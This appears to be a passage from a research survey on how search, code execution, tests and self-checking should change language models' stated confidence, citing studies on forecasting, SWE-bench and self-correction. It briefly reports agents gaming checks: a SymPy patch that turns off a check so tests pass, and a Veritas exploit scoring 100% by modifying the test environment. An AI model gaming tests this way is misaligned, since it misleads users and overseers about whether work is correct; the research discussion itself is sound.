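The columns for all questions are calculated from the overall accuracies. A subset can't contain more errors than the full set, but only Haiku's row meets this condition throughout. GPT-5-mini's row breaks it with search, and the rows for GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.6 break it both with and without search. Without search, GPT-5 has more than twice as many errors in the subset as in the full set. The appendices don't explain the mismatch. They report that answers to two wordings of the confidence question correlated at 0.84 to 0.88, but this shows only that the confidence numbers were fairly stable. They also say the error analysis sampled 150 wrong answers per model on the older facts, which is more than the outcome tables contain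 for any model except Haiku. The percentages for causes of failure are therefore best treated as rough.

Search improved accuracy even after accounting for these problems. The outcome tables and the accuracies by number of searches imply that GPT-5 got 82% to 84% right with search, not 91%, and Sonnet 78% to 80%, not 87%. Those figures are still above their closed-book accuracies of 75.5% and 73.1%, though the size of the gain is uncertain for both models. Haiku's gain, from 41% to 75%, is the most trustworthy.

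Search may well have made these models overconfident, but the scores can't support that finding until they are corrected. Comparing average stated confidence with accuracy in each condition would do much to settle the question.

There are other reasons to expect overconfidence. Xuan and colleagues, who compared search with code in a pilot study, point out that a faulty program often produces an error message, while a web search nearly always returns something, relevant or not. They suggest that a model mistakes finding text for finding the answer, and treats searching itself as due diligence. However, *TimeSeek* (2026), a study of forecasting models, cites 2025 work by Lacombe and colleagues in which search improved calibration on general questions.

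### Confidence after a long search

*Look It Up* allowed two searches, but many current systems make dozens before they answer. *BrowseConf* (Ou, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested how reliable a model's stated confidence is after such a long session. It gave two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-V3.1, questions from BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find on the web. Each model could run as many searches and read as many pages as it needed before giving an answer and a confidence score from 0 to 100.

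Both models were badly overconfident. At most 53% of the answers with a stated confidence of 90 to 94 were right (DeepSeek's figure). Users could still use the scores to choose between answers, because almost none of the answers below 70 were right, and accuracy above 95 was more than double the overall average, which was about 30% for DeepSeek.

The instructions may have made the overconfidence worse. They told the models to assume that every question had an answer and never to reply that they couldn't find it. A model that found nothing still had to give an answer, and could only signal this through its confidence number. Some wrong answers did get low numbers, but many got high ones. The experiment had no closed-book condition, so it can't show whether searching caused the overconfidence or whether the models would have been just as confident guessing without it.

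Ou and colleagues then used the ranking to decide when the model should retry a question. If its confidence fell below a threshold, the model tried again, up to ten times. If no attempt reached the threshold, the system kept the most confident answer. They chose the threshold using separate questions. On BrowseComp, this raised gpt-oss-120b's accuracy from 34% to 52%, with an average of 3.8 attempts per question. Taking the most common answer from ten attempts gave 47.5%. A version that showed the model its earlier low-confidence answers and asked for a different one reached 54.5%. DeepSeek's accuracy rose from 29.5% to about 41%, but it needed almost six attempts per question.

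A system can use even a badly calibrated confidence score to decide when to try again. The score would still need correcting before a user saw it, and retrying doesn't correct it. Each extra attempt also gives the model another chance to be confidently wrong. At least one of ten attempts by gpt-oss-120b was right in 70% of cases, but choosing the answer by confidence missed many of the right ones.

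### When a search helps

A model's confidence should rise after a search only as much as searching improves its answers. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured that improvement question by question. In their main task, seven models described 500 people, places and other things that users had mentioned in real ChatGPT conversations. Each model did this without search, with a required search that returned up to five snippets, and with the choice of whether to search. Another model then split each description into separate claims, checked them and gave the description a factuality score between 0 and 1.

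| | No search | Always search | Model's choice (share searched) | Best in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.80 (56%) | 0.88 |
| Mistral 3.1 24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 (100%) | 0.83 |

Searching every time helped all the models on average, but GPT-5.5, the strongest, gained only 0.01 points because improvements in some descriptions were nearly offset by declines in others. On this task, "I searched for this" is therefore hardly a reason to trust a GPT-5.5 description more. It would be a better reason to trust one from Mistral, which gained 0.13 when forced to search, but Mistral never searched when searching was optional.

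The last column takes the better of the no-search and always-search answers for each question, which nobody could do in advance. GPT-5.5's output varied randomly, so the better of two no-search answers would probably also beat a single one. Some of the gap between 0.86 and 0.94 is therefore due to luck, and better judgment could not close that part.

The same caution applies to a result for GPT-OSS-120B. Search improved 44% of its 350 weaker descriptions and made 32% of its 150 best ones worse. Wu and colleagues conclude that searching can hurt when a model already knows the answer, which is plausible because search snippets can introduce errors. But descriptions that scored near the top had little room to improve, so some would probably have scored lower on any second attempt.

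Wu and colleagues also asked each model whether it needed help. The replies matched neither the models' actual need for help nor their behavior. For example, GPT-5.5 sometimes searched after saying it needed no help. For most of the open-weight models, a small classifier that read their internal activity before they answered was better at predicting which questions they would get wrong. When this classifier decided when to search, GPT-OSS-120B's score rose from 0.72 to 0.76 and Mistral's from 0.70 to 0.79, though both models searched many more times. The models' internal activity seems to contain information about what they know that their statements leave out.

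Predicting whether a search would help was much harder, and classifiers trained to do it brought little improvement. They would have had to predict what the search engine would return and how the model would use it.

### Forecasting, where no page has the answer

All the questions so far have answers somewhere on the web. Forecasting questions are about events that haven't happened yet, so a search can supply evidence but not the answer. The model gives a probability that the event will happen, and always answering 50% results in a Brier score of 0.25.

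When a model is tested on forecasting past events, its search results may reveal the outcome. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, give the example of asking whether Alphabet's shares would reach $190 by December 2024. A harmless query such as "Google stock price analysis" can return an article that reports what happened, even if the search engine is told to exclude later pages. They estimated that about 1.65% of their search results leaked such information. Removing every response that their detector flagged changed the Brier score only from 0.1159 to 0.1161.

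Alur and colleagues built a system at the investment firm Bridgewater that has several agents search the news independently and then combines their forecasts. On ForecastBench, a standard set of questions, searching improved the Brier score from 0.123 to 0.114. The weakest search method, in which the model wrote three queries in advance and couldn't follow up on the results, scored 0.122, hardly better than no search. This may explain why two research groups found no benefit from search in 2024. Alur and colleagues add that earlier systems often saw the prediction-market price, which already reflects much of the news. On questions from these markets, seeing the price improved a model's score without search from 0.116 to 0.103, while search without the price improved it to 0.085.

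Some markets were still open in August 2025, so there was no outcome to leak. On the 64 of these that closed within days, the system scored 0.100 with search and 0.361 without it. The market prices scored 0.111, too close to the system's score with search to separate the two on so few questions. A large gain from search is unsurprising when recent news decides the outcome, but the score without search was far worse than the 0.25 for saying 50% every time, because the system gave confident forecasts about current events it had no means of following.

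Alur and colleagues found that the same kind of system tended to err the other way when it had search. The models hedged, giving perhaps 60% to an event that deserved 85%. Applying a formula that moves every forecast away from 50%, turning 70% into 81%, for example, improved the ForecastBench score from 0.114 to 0.108. Part of the hedging may come from averaging ten forecasts, since a few outliers pull the average towards the middle. Still, the result is evidence against a general rule that models with search are overconfident.

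Small models can make worse forecasts with news articles than without them. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, tested two small models on 500 ForecastBench questions, using only articles that a crawler had collected before the forecast date. The events in question happened 15% of the time.

| | Brier score | ECE | Average forecast | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, no news | 0.159 | 0.183 | 33% | 0.71 |
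| Qwen2.5-7B, with news | 0.250 | 0.343 | 49% | 0.72 |
| Hermes-3-8B, no news | 0.192 | 0.270 | 42% | 0.72 |
| Hermes-3-8B, with news | 0.226 | 0.325 | 48% | 0.75 |
| Always 15% | 0.127 | – | 15% | – |

News made both models slightly better at ranking likely events above unlikely ones, but much worse at estimating their probabilities. The average forecast rose with the number of articles a model received, from 20% with none to 46% with three to five. The models seem to have treated coverage of a possible event as a sign that it would happen. But newspapers write about possible resignations and ceasefires whether or not they happen, so the existence of an article often has a likelihood ratio not far above 1. Telling Qwen to consider base rates and giving it fewer, more relevant articles improved its score with news to 0.184, which was still worse than its score without news.

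Larger models can neglect base rates too. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) tested five frontier models on prediction-market questions, and only one did better than the base rate. Their expected calibration errors ranged from 0.12 to 0.40, and longer reasoning made calibration worse.

Whether news helps also depends on the subject. In *TimeSeek*, search improved forecasts about economic data and sport, but often made no difference to forecasts about politics, science and technology, or made them worse. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) likewise found that recent news made some forecasts better and others worse. It attributed the worse ones to rumours, too much weight on the latest events, and shifts in the meaning of a question's terms.

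*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* reports that its forecasting model, EF-8B, was right on 86% to 94% of questions when the retrieved articles mentioned the correct answer, and on 26% to 33% when they didn't. Some of that difference must come from the questions, since an outcome that reporters have already named is probably easier to predict. Even so, knowing that a model searched tells us very little about whether the articles it found mention the correct answer. The model would have to judge that from the articles themselves and state its confidence accordingly.

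### People who search

People also confuse access to information with knowledge. The psychologists Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Frank Keil tested this in a series of experiments published in 2015. In the basic design, one group looked up explanations on the internet for questions such as how a zip works, while another group was given the same questions but didn't use the internet. Both groups then rated how well they could explain unrelated subjects without looking anything up. The people who had searched rated themselves higher, even when their searches had found no answer.

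That last detail resembles the explanation by Xuan and colleagues, in which searching raises confidence whatever it finds. The psychologist Adrian Ward reported a related effect in 2021. He found that people who had used Google to answer general-knowledge questions expected to do better on a later test without it. The parallel with language models is loose, because these people overestimated their own knowledge, whereas a model in the studies above rates one particular answer, which the search may have improved.

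People's confidence also matters because they decide whether to check what a model tells them. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), participants could ask an AI system for advice on a task. Among those who declined, more confident people gave more complete answers, but among those who took the advice, more confident people gave less complete ones. Participants chose whether to ask, so the two groups may have differed from the start. The AI's advice left out a piece of information that few participants supplied, and their confidence in themselves or in the AI did little to predict who would.

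## Comparisons with and without running code

Xuan and colleagues suspect that search makes a model overconfident because a search nearly always returns something, whereas a faulty program often crashes. Their pilot study compares the two kinds of tool using three versions of a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The first answered directly, the second had instructions to use a tool, and the third had also been trained with reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for reaching right answers with the tool.

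The search half used factual questions from two standard sets, Natural Questions and HotpotQA. In the code half, the model could run Python while solving mathematics problems from MATH-500 and from AIME, a much harder American school competition.

The measure is each version's average confidence on questions that all three versions got wrong. Restricting it to shared mistakes prevents a version from looking better just because it failed on different questions. Lower confidence is better, since every answer counted is wrong.

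| | Right: direct | Right: prompted | Right: trained | Confidence when wrong: direct | Prompted | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search: Natural Questions | 15.5% | 34.3% | 43.1% | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 |
| Search: HotpotQA | 18.7% | 22.4% | 27.4% | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 |
| Code: AIME 2024 | 12.2% | 4.4% | 18.2% | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.868 |
| Code: AIME 2025 | 15.7% | 5.8% | 19.8% | 0.968 | 0.904 | 0.879 |
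| Code: MATH-500 | 63.4% | 48.6% | 77.0% | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 |

At every step, confidence in wrong answers rose with search and fell with code. The differences between the direct and trained versions were statistically significant.

This pattern fits Xuan and colleagues' explanation. They acknowledge that a program can run without errors and still print a wrong answer, so the protection is only partial. They add that search results often share words with the question, and the model can mistake this overlap for support.

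The explanation is plausible, but the pilot doesn't test it. A test would compare the model's confidence after a crash with its confidence after a clean run, but these averages combine the two.

### Did code improve calibration?

A confidence of 0.87 in wrong answers is still very high. The measure also does not account for accuracy, which the tools changed a great deal. Prompting the model to use code lowered its accuracy on MATH-500 from 63.4% to 48.6% and cut its right answers on AIME 2024 by almost two thirds. Presumably the small model often failed to write a working program for a problem it could have solved in words.

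Subtracting accuracy from confidence gives a rough estimate of how overconfident each version was overall. The estimate assumes the model was about as sure of its right answers as of its wrong ones. The last column gives the ECE that Xuan and colleagues report for the trained versions, and the estimates are close to it.

| | Direct (estimate) | Prompted (estimate) | Trained (estimate) | Trained (reported ECE) |
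|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search: Natural Questions | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Search: HotpotQA | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Code: AIME 2024 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Code: AIME 2025 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Code: MATH-500 | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.12 | 0.15 |

By this estimate, search improved calibration on Natural Questions, because accuracy rose by 28 percentage points and confidence in wrong answers rose by only 7. Search made little difference on HotpotQA. Prompting the model to use code made calibration worse on all three sets of problems, and only the trained version was better calibrated than the direct version.

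When the model in the pilot was wrong, it sounded more confident if it had searched and less confident if it had run code. This matters to a user who relies on low confidence as a warning, but it doesn't support the general conclusion that search harms calibration and code helps it.

Even the narrower finding is hard to interpret because the two tools were tested on different questions. Without tools, the model was already 97% sure of its wrong answers in mathematics, so its confidence had almost no room to rise. On factual questions it started at 86% to 88%. Testing both tools on the same questions would separate the effect of the tool from that of the subject.

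The lower confidence with code also didn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. On AIME 2024, the trained version's AUROC was 0.49, no better than chance, although this figure is imprecise because the competition has only 30 problems. A training method from the same paper that rewards calibrated confidence reduced the ECE on the two AIME sets only to 0.57 and 0.52. Xuan and colleagues tested only models with up to 7 billion parameters, and say it is unclear how the pattern changes with size.

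### Agents that predict their own success

Larger models are overconfident about longer programming tasks too. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro to three frontier models of the time. Each task is to change a real software project, typically by about 100 lines across four files. The benchmark grades the change, called a *patch*, with tests the model hasn't seen.

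A second copy of the same model estimated the chance of success before, during and after the work. It was given the task and the project's files beforehand, the session so far during the work, and the finished patch afterwards. In one variant of the final stage, it was told to look for bugs before giving a number.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
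| Predicted before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Predicted a quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Predicted halfway | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| Predicted three quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| Predicted afterwards | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Predicted afterwards, looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |

The predictions made before and after the work came from copies of the model that could read files but not run code or tests. The figures of 73%, 77% and 61% are therefore predictions based only on reading, and the study doesn't show how confident a model is after testing its patch.

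The predictions made during the work are more relevant here because the session record includes the output of the agent's commands. All three models' predictions fell steadily, but by almost as much on tasks the agent solved as on tasks it failed. Claude's fell slightly more on the tasks it solved. The models seem to have reacted to the ordinary difficulties of a long session without being able to distinguish the ones that mattered. When a new instance of Claude was given only the finished patch, the average prediction was back up to 61%.

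In one task, which involved a web browser's dark mode, the copy that made the first prediction estimated a 45% chance of success because it wasn't sure of the name of a setting. The copy that saw the patch found the logic sound and estimated 82%, but the patch failed.

Telling the reviewer to look for bugs lowered its confidence. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the reduction was about the same for good and bad patches, so the instruction didn't help distinguish them. Kaddour and colleagues got better calibration by rescaling the ordinary predictions afterwards, which cut the ECE from 0.42 to 0.01. But rescaling doesn't change how the model ranks patches, and the AUROC was only 0.58. For Claude and Gemini, the instruction lowered confidence more on bad patches than on good ones, although the samples were too small to be sure of the difference.

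Flaws in the benchmark may explain some of the apparent overconfidence. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro tasks are broken, often because the tests require details that the task description leaves out. Suppose that 30 of the 100 tasks were broken, and that each model wrote a good patch for all 30 but failed the tests. The true success rates would then be 65%, 52% and 57%. Even under this extreme assumption, the predictions of 73% and 77% would be too high, and Claude's prediction of 61% would be slightly too high.

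Newer models have also become better at the tasks. OpenAI reports that the best pass rate on the benchmark's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A model that predicted a 73% chance of success on every task would now be slightly underconfident, even if it were no better at judging its own work.

### Patches that pass the tests and are wrong

An agent that can run tests has better evidence that its patch is correct than one that can only read the patch. How much better depends on how often wrong patches pass the tests. Several groups have measured this on SWE-bench Verified, an older set of 500 tasks that human reviewers screened for quality.

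Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined patches by three agents that had passed the benchmark's tests. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed in their own fix. When the researchers ran all of each project's tests, 7.8% of the passing patches failed. They then had a language model write tests to look for inputs on which a patch behaved differently from the developers' fix, and found such inputs for 29.6% of the patches.

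Because a difference isn't necessarily a mistake, the researchers inspected 77 of these patches by hand. They judged 22 wrong and 4 right, but couldn't decide about the other 51. Counting only the patches judged wrong, they estimate that about 11% of all passing patches are wrong. If all the undecided ones were wrong too, the figure would be about 31%.

One of the wrong patches was for SymPy, a Python library for algebra. The library rejects points with imaginary coordinates, but in one mode it also rejected ordinary points. The agent's patch turned the check off in that mode. Ordinary points then worked and the tests passed, but the library also accepted points with imaginary coordinates, which it should still have rejected.

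In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote stronger tests for the same benchmark. They had a language model produce subtly wrong patches that passed the existing tests, then write new tests to catch them. The top 30 agents had produced 11,041 patches that passed the original tests, and the new tests rejected 2,184 of these (20%). In one task, the program had to give a database password to another program as text. The original tests used only passwords that were already text, so they passed 25 patches that would fail on a password stored as a number.

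Stronger tests can be too strict. Yu and colleagues found 53 tasks where their new tests required details of the developers' own fix. They corrected those tests before counting 2,184 rejected patches. Excluding the 53 tasks reduces the number of rejected patches to 1,683, or 15%.

### What a pass is worth

We can estimate the likelihood ratio of a pass from these counts. The 30 agents each attempted 500 tasks, making 15,000 attempts. If the stronger tests are correct, and every patch that failed the original tests was wrong, the attempts divide as follows.

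| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the original tests | 8,857 | 2,184 |
| Failed the original tests | 0 | 3,959 |

Of 6,143 wrong attempts, 2,184 (36%) passed. The lower count of 1,683 gives 30%. A pass therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 3, close to that of the invented tests in the theory section, and should raise a model's confidence from 70% to between 87% and 89%.

A pass was weaker evidence that the code was correct when it came from the top agent. That agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2% under the stronger tests, so 83 of its 189 wrong attempts (44%) had passed the original tests. At that rate, a pass raises confidence from 70% to only 84%. The original tests may have missed a larger share of its wrong attempts because a better agent makes fewer obvious mistakes, so more of the remaining ones are too subtle for the tests to catch.

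All these figures are approximate. Even the stronger tests must miss some mistakes, so the true share of wrong patches that pass would be higher. The harness can also record the wrong result. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a review of 33 studies, cites an audit in which correcting the software that reads the test logs changed the outcome for 79 patches on SWE-bench Verified. Passes can also be faked. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes an exploit that scored 100% on three benchmarks without solving any task, because the tests ran in an environment that the agent could modify.

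A pass shows even less about whether a project would accept the patch. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR had four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects review 296 patches by AI agents without telling them who had written each one. The maintainers were strict, accepting only 68% of human patches that the projects had merged, but even after METR adjusted for this, about half of the passing AI patches would not have been accepted. The maintainers rejected some patches for poor style and others because they broke other code or didn't fix the problem. METR points out that the agents had no chance to revise their work after feedback, as a human developer would.

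### When a correct program fails

Many correct patches fail the tests, though the estimate above assumed they always pass. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports the company's audit of the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks, or about 82 of the full 500, had tests that reject correct solutions.

The top agent failed 106 tasks, 82 of which had faulty tests. If its patches for all 82 were correct, most of its failed patches would be correct. Right and wrong patches would then pass about equally often (79% and 78%), and the test results would carry almost no information about this agent. Surely fewer of the failed patches were correct than that. METR's maintainers reviewed failed patches for 27 tasks and found a valid one for only 1 of them, though those tasks weren't chosen for being often failed. Still, the more tasks an agent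 solves, the larger the share of its remaining failures that will be due to faulty tests.

Some tests require the wrong behaviour. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes a task in which a program must check that a value is *not* in a list. The number 3 isn't in the list 5, 3.14159, 4, so the check should succeed, but the benchmark's test passes only if the check fails. The developers' program once had the same bug. They later fixed it, but the benchmark uses their original, incorrect tests.

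When a program fails a check, people tend to blame the program first. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports 28 defects in the automated checks its team built for a set of programming tasks. Of these defects, 24 made the checks reject correct work. In all but one case, the team had initially blamed the model. One clue to a faulty check was that several separately generated programs agreed with each other and disagreed with the check, although the programs could have shared a mistake.

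A model whose program fails a test should compare the test with the request before changing anything. If it rewrites a correct program to satisfy a faulty test, the new program will pass but be wrong.

### Tests that a model writes

Outside benchmarks, an agent often has no tests for the problem it is fixing, so it writes some. If it has misread the task, its tests can contain the same mistake (see the theory section). Wu, Feng and colleagues measured how much such tests miss on 449 tasks. Among patches that passed tests generated by a language-model system, 22% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 33% of GPT-4o's failed the benchmark's own tests, which the models hadn't seen.

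The models then revised their patches using the results of the generated tests.

| | Passed the generated tests | Of these, passed the hidden tests | Of these, failed the hidden tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, first attempt | 229 | 179 | 50 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, after revision | 251 | 187 | 64 |
| GPT-4o, first attempt | 176 | 118 | 58 |
| GPT-4o, after revision | 198 | 127 | 71 |

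Revision gave each model 22 more passes. Claude gained 8 correct patches and 14 wrong ones that passed, and GPT-4o gained 9 and 13. These are net changes, and both models are old, but a pass after revision still seems to be much weaker evidence that a patch works than a pass on the first attempt. Revision was worth doing because it produced more working patches, but it made the test results a less reliable guide to which patches worked.

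A common but undemanding way to judge a generated test is to check whether it fails on the original program and passes on the developers' fix. Wu, Feng and colleagues describe a benchmark, SWEPatchTest, on which the best system's tests passed this check on 59% of tasks but correctly accepted or rejected every patch in a large collection on only 9%. A single misjudged patch counts as a failure on the second measure, so the tests may still have judged most patches correctly.

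In *Veritas*, by contrast, when coding agents produced a working test, it erred mainly by rejecting correct solutions. Zhang and colleagues had eight harnesses, all running the same model, write tests without seeing any solution. The tests' agreement with the official verdicts, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance), ranged from 0.40 to 0.72 on SWE-bench Verified. No harness exceeded 0.47 on a set of command-line tasks.

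The two results are compatible. On SWE-bench Verified, the wrong patches in *Veritas* were either empty, and so easy to reject, or copies of the developers' fix with one line removed. The wrong patches in the other experiment were a model's real attempts, which are more likely to look right and to rest on the same assumptions as the tests.

### What a model can say afterwards

After a program runs without errors, a model can say that it ran cleanly on that input, but should be only slightly more confident that the program is correct. Yu and colleagues classified the errors in 100 of the wrong patches they had caught. In 47 the logic was wrong, and another 35 handled the main case but missed others. Programs with such errors can easily run without crashing.

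Passing tests that other people wrote justifies a larger increase in confidence. A model that was 70% sure its code was right can raise that to somewhere in the 80s and say, "The project's tests pass, so this is very likely right." It can't claim the 99% that the theory section gave for a suite that only 2% of wrong programs pass, because at least 30% of wrong patches passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, even though reviewers had screened its tasks.

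When a model writes its own tests, it should say so, and say whether it changed the program or the tests to get a pass. "It passes the four tests I wrote, after two corrections" lets the user see that the tests also guided the corrections. If one of its tests fails, the model shouldn't assume that the program is wrong. It can work out the correct output by hand from the user's request, then decide whether to change the program or the test.

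## Self-verification with and without outside feedback

When a model runs tests on its own Python program, it sees what the program did, even if it chose the tests badly. It gets no new information if it only rereads its answer, though it may write "I double-checked" in both cases. Rereading should make the model more confident only if it is more likely to approve a right answer than a wrong one, and researchers have disagreed about whether models can do that.

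### The early dispute

In 2023, Aman Madaan and colleagues published Self-Refine, a method in which a model writes an answer, criticises it and rewrites it. They reported an average gain of about 20 percentage points across seven tasks, such as speeding up code and writing dialogue, but almost no gain on mathematics problems. Other groups reported gains on reasoning problems.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested self-correction on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. Each model answered a question, reviewed its answer and then answered again with the review in its prompt. It received no feedback on whether it was right. The table gives the percentage of right answers.

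| | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K: GPT-3.5 | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GSM8K: GPT-4 | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GSM8K: GPT-4-Turbo | 91.5 | 88.0 | 90.0 |
| GSM8K: Llama-2 | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 |
| CommonSenseQA: GPT-3.5 | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| CommonSenseQA: GPT-4 | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| CommonSenseQA: GPT-4-Turbo | 84.0 | 81.5 | 83.0 |
| CommonSenseQA: Llama-2 | 64.0 | 37.5 | 36.5 |

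No model improved on either set. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three quarters of the time, and when it changed an answer, it was more likely to make a correct one wrong than to fix a mistake. Its accuracy fell sharply on CommonSenseQA, possibly because the wrong options often look relevant. Huang and colleagues suspect that asking the model to review its answer pushed it towards one of them.

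The evidence that reviewing does harm is weaker for GPT-4-Turbo, for which the experiment shows only that reviewing didn't help. The model answered just 200 questions from each set, so its final loss on CommonSenseQA was only two questions. When the request was worded differently, it ended one question below its first score on each set.

### Why earlier studies had found gains

Two of the earlier studies stopped the model from revising once its answer matched the known correct one, so revision could never make a right answer wrong. When Huang and colleagues applied this rule, GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA rose from 75.8% to 89.7%.

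Random guessing would have done almost as well. Each question has five options, so a model that has picked a wrong one has four left. Trying two of those at random would fix half of its mistakes and bring it to 87.9%. Almost all of the gain could therefore come from the stopping rule, which a user can't apply without already knowing the answer.

Self-Refine had a different problem. In one of its tasks, the model had to write a text using a long list of given words, and the request for feedback contained fuller instructions than the first request. Huang and colleagues found that self-correction raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1 with the original prompts. When they put the full instructions in the first request, the model scored 81.8 on its first attempt, and self-correction lowered this to 75.1.

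"Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet" compared a debate between copies of GPT-3.5 with a simple majority vote, using nine responses for each. The debate got 83.0% of GSM8K problems right, and the vote got 88.2%. Separate attempts can be informative because a model that can solve a problem tends to reach the same answer each time, while its mistakes vary. "I solved this nine times and got 42 in eight of them" is therefore better evidence than "I reread my solution," although a misreading of the question would probably recur in all nine attempts.

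### Feedback from a tool or a program

In CRITIC, a method that Zhibin Gou and colleagues published in 2023, the model checks its answer with a tool before revising it. For a factual question it searches the web, and for a mathematics problem it runs a program. With ChatGPT, this raised accuracy by an average of 7 percentage points on three sets of mathematics problems. Gou and colleagues found that the model's criticism of its answers was much less reliable without the tools.

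In 2024, Kaya Stechly, Karthik Valmeekam and Subbarao Kambhampati tested GPT-4 on problems where a program can judge any proposed answer. One was graph colouring, where the model must colour the points of a network so that no two connected points match. GPT-4's performance collapsed when it criticised its own answers, but rose considerably when a correct checking program judged them instead. Most of the benefit remained even when the program told the model only that its answer was wrong and to try again.

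This resembles the stopping rule that Huang and colleagues criticised, since in both cases the model gets a reliable signal when it has succeeded. But a program can verify a colouring by checking each connection, without a solution to compare it with, so a user could run the same program on a new network.

In a 2024 survey, Ryo Kamoi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion. They found no convincing case of a model correcting itself through prompting alone, except on tasks unusually well suited to it. Self-correction worked with reliable outside feedback, and could also work after extensive training.

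### When checking is easier than answering

People often assume that checking an answer is easier than producing it. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how far this is true of language models. They had each model write 128 answers to every question and judge each answer once. They then discarded the answers that scored badly and calculated how much the accuracy of the rest had improved. They call this improvement the *generation-verification gap*:

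$$\text{gap}(f,g) = J\big(f[w(\hat u_g)]\big) - J(f)$$

Here *f* is the model that writes the answers, *g* is the model that judges them, and *J* is the average accuracy. The term *f*[*w*(*û*)] stands for the answers of *f* weighted by the judge's scores. In the simplest case, accepted answers have a weight of 1 and rejected answers 0. In self-verification, *f* and *g* are the same model.

Suppose a model gets 40% of its answers right, and when it checks them, it accepts 80% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it accepts 32 right and 18 wrong, so 64% of the accepted answers are right, 24 points above its overall accuracy. If it accepted right and wrong answers at the same rate, there would be no gain, however strict it was. Accepted answers are more accurate than the full set only when the model is more likely to accept a right answer than a wrong one (a likelihood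 ratio above 1). Only then does "I double-checked" give a reader more reason to trust the answer.

The table shows results for three sizes of Qwen-2, an open-weight model, on trivia questions from Natural Questions and on 4-by-4 sudoku puzzles. The trivia results come from the better of two ways of selecting answers.

| | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia: accuracy | 13.9% | 29.1% | 41.5% |
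| Trivia: gap | 0.0 points | 0.8 points | 0.3 points |
| Sudoku: accuracy | 0.6% | 2.1% | 8.8% |
| Sudoku: gap | 0.0 points | −0.1 points | 17.0 points |

On trivia, self-checking was almost no help at any model size. Song and colleagues explain that judging whether a name is the right answer takes the same knowledge as supplying the name. If a model has learned the wrong name, it will also accept that name when it checks its answer.

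A completed sudoku is much easier to check than to find, because you only have to look for repeated numbers in each row, column and block. The solutions that the largest model accepted were right about 26% of the time, up from 9%, though most were still wrong. That improvement corresponds to a likelihood ratio of roughly 3.6, about the same as for a pass on the SWE-bench Verified tests in the previous section. The smaller models gained nothing, so a task that is easy to check in principle can still be too hard for a particular model to check.

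The gap also depends on which model wrote the answers. In experiments where one model judged another's answers, the gap was larger when the judge was more capable and smaller when the writer was, because a more capable writer's mistakes were harder to find. A model that gets better at answering therefore also needs to get better at checking, or its approval of an answer will be weaker evidence that the answer is correct.

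Song and colleagues also repeated the process, training the model on the answers it had accepted and then having it answer and judge again. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds. Combining different ways of asking for a judgment helped more. In one test of the largest Qwen-2 model, accepting only answers that passed all three methods gave a gap of 3.7 points, compared with 2.5 for the best single method.

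These were old models without the further training that turns a language model into an assistant, so their exact figures don't apply to current models, though the explanation for the trivia result probably does. A closed-book model that gives someone's date of birth shouldn't become more sure of it by asking itself again. But if it solves an equation, it can check the solution by substituting it back in, which uses different steps from the ones that produced it. Reporting the check, as in "I substituted *x* = 3 and both sides came to 14", also gives the user something to verify.

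### Models trained to check their own proofs

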